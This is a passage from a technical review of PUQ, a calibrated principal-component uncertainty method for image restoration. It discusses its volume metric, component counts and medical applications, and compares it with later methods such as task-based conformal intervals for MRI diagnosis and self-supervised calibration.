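| Super-resolution, 8 by 8 patches | 11.1 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Inpainting, 8 by 8 patches | 39.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Colorization, whole pictures | 2.2 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ |

The gap is larger for inpainting mostly because the number of components, k, varies widely between patches (standard deviation 11.8). The formula grows exponentially with k, so patches with many components raise the average. Accounting for this variation raises the calculated value to about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

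For whole colorized pictures, making every interval ten times shorter would lower the volume by only 10%, while changing epsilon from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁶ would multiply it by about 6,000. The volume therefore depends mainly on epsilon and the number of components, and its ratio to a pixelwise volume of 0.14 is not meaningful.

The formula also affects calibration, because DA-PUQ selects the valid settings with the smallest volume. Dropping one component lowers the volume more than any realistic widening of the remaining intervals raises it, so the procedure favors few components with wide intervals. Belhasin and colleagues observe wide intervals along the leading components, but they suggest that calibration has to widen them when only about two intervals must meet the whole coverage requirement. Both explanations may be correct.

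This problem mostly doesn't affect the E-PUQ comparison, because E-PUQ keeps all the directions. Its volumes of 0.0023 to 0.019 are millions of times larger than epsilon. Only the last interval has zero length, which lowers the volume by roughly a tenth in a patch with 192 directions.

### How many components are enough

The number of components is the more informative result for DA-PUQ. On patches, DA-PUQ met the reconstruction limit with an average of between 1.6 components in colorization and 39.4 in inpainting (see the table above). RDA-PUQ kept more components but drew fewer candidates. For colorization, it kept 3.8 components from about 12 candidates, while DA-PUQ drew 100. For inpainting, it kept 55.6 components from about 73 candidates, a much smaller reduction in the number drawn.

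For whole colorized pictures, Belhasin and colleagues relaxed the reconstruction limit from 0.05 to 0.1 but applied it to 95% of the values instead of 90%. DA-PUQ kept 2.2 components from 100 candidates, and RDA-PUQ kept 5.5 from about 22. In one portrait, one direction, which mostly changes the color of a hat, accounted for 77% of the variation among the candidates. A user could easily look through two or three such directions.

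Whole-picture super-resolution and inpainting were harder. For these tasks, Belhasin and colleagues calibrated on 1,500 images, which reduced the safety margin, and tested on the remaining 500. For inpainting, they also applied the reconstruction limit to only 80% of the pixels in the missing square. DA-PUQ then needed about 10 components and RDA-PUQ about 100. In super-resolution, each component affected only a few pixels.

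It is surprising that 10 components are enough for super-resolution, since Nehme and colleagues found that five directions removed almost none of the error in a similar enlargement task. The mean image alone may nearly meet the limit, but Belhasin and colleagues do not report its reconstruction loss, so their results do not show how much the components contribute.

The component count also depends heavily on the limit the user chooses. In an ablation study on colorizing 8 by 8 patches, Belhasin and colleagues varied beta, the limit on reconstruction error, while keeping the other settings fixed. DA-PUQ needed about 5 components when beta was 0.04 and about 188 of the possible 192 when beta was 0.02.

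The safety margin helps explain this jump. If the program tests 1,000 pairs of settings on 1,000 images with a Bonferroni correction and delta at 0.05, the measured loss must be below about 0.016 to certify a limit of 0.04. To certify 0.02, it must be below about 0.004, or one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Halving the limit therefore cuts the allowed measured loss to about a quarter. More calibration images would reduce this effect.

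The other settings mattered less. A higher alpha made the intervals narrower but left the number of components almost unchanged. Changing the share of pixel values under the reconstruction limit had a relatively small effect. In a separate test on whole pictures, drawing fewer candidates increased the number of components needed to meet the same limit.

### Images drawn from the regions

Belhasin and colleagues also compared the regions by eye, which avoids the problems with the volume measure. They sampled points uniformly at random from each region and displayed them as images. The images from the PUQ regions looked like plausible faces in all three tasks. Those from the pixelwise regions looked noisy and unlike real photographs.

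This confirms that a pixelwise box contains mostly impossible images. However, the PUQ pictures came from DA-PUQ or RDA-PUQ, so each is the mean image plus a limited number of directions learned from realistic candidates. Such pictures will usually look smooth even if the directions are wrong. The comparison shows that these flat regions contain plausible images, but the true image generally lies slightly outside them. The comparison is also informal, since Belhasin and colleagues show selected examples and report no ratings by human viewers.

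## The medical case and the response of other researchers

Deep learning has made errors in reconstructed medical images harder to notice. When a measurement contains too little information, older methods leave recognizable artifacts that radiologists learn to spot, as Wen, Ahmad and Schniter explain in *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* (2024). A deep network can instead produce a sharp, normal-looking image that differs from the truth in ways that matter for a diagnosis. Wen and colleagues warn that these false details, called hallucinations, can lead to harmful misdiagnoses.

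A full magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan is slow and uncomfortable, and any movement can spoil it. Accelerated MRI collects only a fraction of the measurements, such as one eighth, and software reconstructs the image from them. Many images fit the same data, so torn cartilage in a knee may appear in some and not in others. A clinician who sees only one image cannot tell whether a tear in it comes from the measurements or was added by the software.

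Belhasin and colleagues name medical diagnosis and astronomy as fields that need statistical limits on how far gray values may deviate. In principle, PUQ could show a clinician the main ways the true scan might differ from the one on screen, with a calibrated range for each. But the experiments used only photographs of faces, so nobody has yet shown that PUQ helps with medical images.

The method weights errors by variance, which is a particular concern in medical imaging because a small detail can decide a diagnosis. Suppose a scan has 256 by 256 pixels, each with an independent standard deviation of 0.02, and half of the candidate images also contain a lesion that changes 25 pixels by 0.2. The lesion accounts for about 1% of the total variance, so the interval for its direction could miss the true image every time and add only about 0.01 to a coverage loss that is allowed to average 0.1.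 The guarantee would therefore offer little protection against an error in the lesion, although a clinician looking through the components might well see it, because it would still be the direction with the most variance.

### From pulse signals to electrocardiograms

The closest medical follow-up concerns heart signals rather than images. In *Uncertainty-Aware PPG-2-ECG for Enhanced Cardiovascular Diagnosis Using Diffusion Models* (2024), Belhasin, Kligvasser and colleagues converted optical pulse signals to electrocardiograms (ECGs). Elad and Rivlin were co-authors, but Romano was not. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Many smartwatches instead use light to measure the pulse from changes in blood volume, a method that is more convenient but less informative. Several ECGs can fit the same pulse signal, so the conversion is an inverse problem.

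A diffusion model generates 100 candidate ECGs for each pulse signal of about eight seconds. A classifier gives each candidate a score for a heart condition, and the program averages the scores. If 60 candidates score 0.9 and 40 score 0.1, the result is 0.58. Earlier methods classified a single ECG, either one random candidate or an average signal.

Belhasin and colleagues prove that averaging the scores gives the true probability of the condition given the pulse signal, under three assumptions. The diffusion model must sample from the exact posterior, the classifier must give the correct probability for every ECG, and the pulse signal must contain no information about the condition beyond what the ECG contains. Real models satisfy the first two assumptions only approximately.

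The team trained the diffusion model on hospital recordings from more than 10,000 patients, which contain both ECG and pulse signals but no ready-made diagnostic labels. For the main test, the team therefore used a collection of 88,253 labeled ECGs. These ECGs had no matching pulse signals, so the team generated them with a second diffusion model. The results below are averages over 11 heart conditions. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random recording with the condition higher than a random recording without it. Sensitivity is the share of cases the classifier detects, and specificity is the share of recordings without the condition that it classifies as negative.

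| Input to the classifier | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ECG | 0.944 | 66.8% | 98.0% |
| 100 candidate ECGs, scores averaged | 0.850 | 29.0% | 97.8% |
| Synthetic pulse signal, no conversion | 0.786 | 28.5% | 96.9% |
| One random candidate ECG | 0.746 | 32.2% | 95.1% |
| Average of the candidate ECGs | 0.729 | 25.4% | 95.6% |

Averaging the scores clearly improved the ranking of patients, but it detected fewer cases than using a single random candidate. Belhasin and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of many of the conditions and suggest that their method is better at ruling conditions out. The fixed decision threshold of 0.5 probably contributes, because averaging pulls extreme scores toward the middle and leaves fewer scores for a rare condition above the threshold. Lowering the threshold would detect more cases but also cause more false alarms.

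The results also varied by condition. The AUROC was 0.98 for sinus tachycardia, a fast but regular heartbeat, but only 0.72 for first-degree AV block, a delay in the heart's electrical conduction. With the original ECG, the AUROC was at least 0.96 for both.

A smaller test used real pulse signals from 400 patients, half of them with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. As before, averaging the scores did better than every alternative except using the original ECG. The labels came from searching the patients' cardiac reports for key phrases, so some may be wrong. Belhasin and colleagues acknowledge that they relied partly on synthetic pulse signals and that their real recordings came from hospitals, not wearable devices. They also call for more work on hallucinated signals.

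An appendix to the study uses PUQ's reconstruction error to measure how much the candidate ECGs vary, though the study does not build PUQ's calibrated regions. Rebuilding the true ECG with a small error took far more than 100 principal components, many more than for the three image tasks. Belhasin and colleagues call this result misleading, because many of the differences between candidates have no medical meaning. For most conditions, the classifier gave nearly the same score to most of the candidates for a given pulse signal. The uncertainty region can therefore be large even when the diagnosis is fairly certain, which is a serious limitation for PUQ as a medical tool.

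The appendix also describes a calibrated way to decline to classify uncertain signals. It sets a confidence threshold above which the error rate is meant to stay under a chosen limit. As written, the procedure does not deliver this guarantee. The published formula calculates the safety margin from the whole calibration set, although only the signals above the threshold count toward the error rate. If 1,000 of 10,000 signals pass and delta is 0.1, the margin should be about 0.034, but the formula gives 0.011. The procedure also chooses among many thresholds without correcting for multiple tests.

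### Citations and a faster alternative

The PUQ paper appeared in the journal *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2024, after a workshop version at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023. Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted 12 works citing the journal paper as of April 2026. The full number is probably higher because Crossref misses many preprints and conference papers, but the response has been modest. Most researchers who cite PUQ describe it as an earlier approach and propose a different one.

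Nehme and colleagues also describe uncertainty with principal components but avoid the slow sampling. Their network learns the components from the errors of an ordinary restoration model. For each training picture, the program subtracts the model's restored image from the true one and rewards the network for directions along which this error is large. Because the network has to predict directions for new pictures without seeing the true image, it must learn which errors are typical of similar inputs.

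The network outputs all its directions at once and makes them perpendicular. The program holds the earlier directions fixed while it adjusts a later one, so the first direction still captures the most variation. The length of each raw output encodes the variance along that direction.

For faces with the mouth area missing, the average error of the restored image was 12.23. Removing the part of this error along the network's five components lowered it to 10.27, compared with 9.72 for the best diffusion sampler. For missing eyes, the corresponding errors were 11.43 and 10.3. The network is therefore somewhat less accurate than the sampler but far faster.

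Learning from real errors may also help with features that the diffusion model never generates. PUQ's components miss these features, but a network trained on the difference between restored and true images could learn that restored images often lack them.

Nehme and colleagues also applied their method to microscope images, which makes their study closer to medicine than the PUQ experiments. The task was to use one fluorescent stain to predict another, which marks cell nuclei. Some components added or removed whole cells. A biologist counting cells in a drug experiment would see from this that some of them may not exist.

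The best argument for PUQ is that its calibration provides a guarantee, which the method of Nehme and colleagues lacks. They concede that their components may be biased because the network learns them from the same pictures as the restoration model, and they suggest correcting this with a separate calibration set. Their network also has a fixed number of components, while DA-PUQ selects the number for each picture.

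A user could add PUQ's calibration to their network only if they had enough data. With alpha and delta at 0.1, Learn then Test needs at least 22 calibration images, even if the measured loss is zero, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1. The microscopy study had 1,748 image pairs for training but only five for testing.

### Bounding the diagnosis instead of the image

Wen and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that PUQ, like pixelwise and latent-space methods, does not directly measure how restoration errors affect a later task, such as a diagnosis. A small difference between two scans may change the treatment even when a larger one would be harmless.

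Their 2024 study demonstrates the alternative on a single task, detecting a torn meniscus (a piece of knee cartilage) in accelerated MRI. A generative model generates 32 candidate scans, and a classifier gives each a probability of a tear. The program takes a low and a high percentile of these probabilities and adjusts them on calibration data, using Romano's conformalized quantile regression. The resulting interval contains the classifier's output for the true scan with a chosen probability. An interval from 0.1 to 0.9 means the measurements are not enough to determine whether there is a tear, while one from 0.85 to 0.9 means a full scan would hardly change the classifier's answer.

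The width of this interval can also be used to decide when to stop scanning. In a simulation, Wen and colleagues started with one sixteenth of the measurements and added more until the interval was narrower than 0.1. On average, this required about one seventh of a full set of measurements, compared with half for a method whose interval has the same width for every patient. The test covered only eight knees, and the researchers describe the application as preliminary.

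The guarantee applied to each round of scanning separately, not to the round at which the procedure stopped. Their 2025 paper fixes this with a method that covers several targets at once. It uses a separate set of examples to convert each target's error score to a percentile, which puts all the scores on the same scale. For each calibration case, it keeps only the highest percentile, and it sets the limits from these values. The intervals therefore have joint coverage at the chosen level, and no target gets a much wider margin than necessary.

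In a test with one eighth of the MRI measurements, the intervals were for a classifier's probabilities of five knee conditions. The goal was for all five intervals to be correct together in 90% of cases, and they were in 90.0%, averaged over 10,000 random splits of the data. This guarantee is easier to interpret than PUQ's weighted average, because a clinician can understand that all five intervals will be correct for nine patients out of ten.

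The intervals describe the classifier's output, not the patient's condition. If the classifier would miss a tear even on a perfect scan, a narrow interval around its wrong answer still counts as correct. The method also needs a suitable classifier and can't flag a finding that the classifier wasn't trained to detect. PUQ, by contrast, needs no predefined task, so a radiologist could use it to look for unexpected differences.

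This is the strongest argument for PUQ, but it holds only if the important differences appear among the first few components. For a known diagnostic question, the task-based approach is more useful. The pulse study supports this because its classification scores were much more stable than the signals.

### Calibrating without true images

PUQ also needs true images for calibration, and in many fields these are unavailable. Tamo Amougou, Pereyra and Pascal (2025), in *Self-supervised conformal prediction for uncertainty quantification in Poisson imaging problems*, point out that recovering the true image is the purpose of image restoration. They give the example of positron emission tomography (PET) scans of the brain, for which only noisy, blurred measurements are available.

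Their solution is to estimate the error from the measurement alone. The simplest version, from earlier work that Pereyra co-wrote, applies to ordinary Gaussian noise with a known variance σ². Let x be the measurement with m values, ŷ the restored image and A the known process that turns an image into a measurement. The estimated error is

‖x − Aŷ‖² / m − σ² + (2σ² / m) · Σ ∂(Aŷ)ᵢ / ∂xᵢ

The first term compares the measurement with the one the restored image would have produced. The second removes the part of this difference that noise would cause anyway. The third corrects for restorations that copy the noise. For example, if denoising software returns the picture unchanged, the first term is zero and the sum equals m. The estimate is then σ², which is the correct average error.

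Tamo Amougou and colleagues extend this approach to Poisson noise, the random variation that comes from counting individual particles of light. They calibrated on 900 noisy pictures and tested on 200 others, once for noise removal and once for blur removal. The regions contained the true image about as often as intended, and the results were close to those from calibrating with true images. Unlike PUQ's guarantee, this coverage applies to the whole image. But the region consists of all images within a certain distance of the restored one, so it doesn't show which features might differ.

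The approach cannot replace PUQ's calibration in the tasks that Belhasin and colleagues studied, because it requires a known measurement process that does not completely erase any part of the image. Aldridge, Liaudat and colleagues note in *Self-Supervised Conformal Prediction with Equivariant Bootstrapping for Image Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) that such error estimates do not capture errors in whatever the measurement process erases. They apply the approach to mapping dark matter, where no true maps exist and simulated ones depend on assumptions about cosmology. The measurement there loses almost nothing except the map's overall average.

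In colorization, super-resolution and inpainting, most of the uncertainty is about information missing from the degraded image. In colorization, for example, a red hat and a green hat with the same gray value would get the same estimated error, so PUQ needs the true images to check its intervals.

Reference images are available for accelerated MRI. Wen and colleagues took complete scans and discarded some of the measurements, which gave them both a realistic input and the reference image. PUQ could use the same data. The shortage of reference images is worse for rare diseases or small groups of patients, where even complete scans are few. Bashari, Romano and colleagues add synthetic examples to a small calibration set, which might help in these cases. But their guarantee concerns coverage, whereas PUQ limits average losses, so their method would need adapting.

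It is unclear whether any of these newer methods gives better results than PUQ on the same images. Nehme and colleagues compared their components with those from diffusion samples, but not with PUQ's calibrated regions. Wen and colleagues compared their 2025 method only with other methods for several targets. *QUTCC* (2025), which concerns calibrated uncertainty estimates for restored images, cites PUQ. No experimental comparison with PUQ's calibrated regions appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026.
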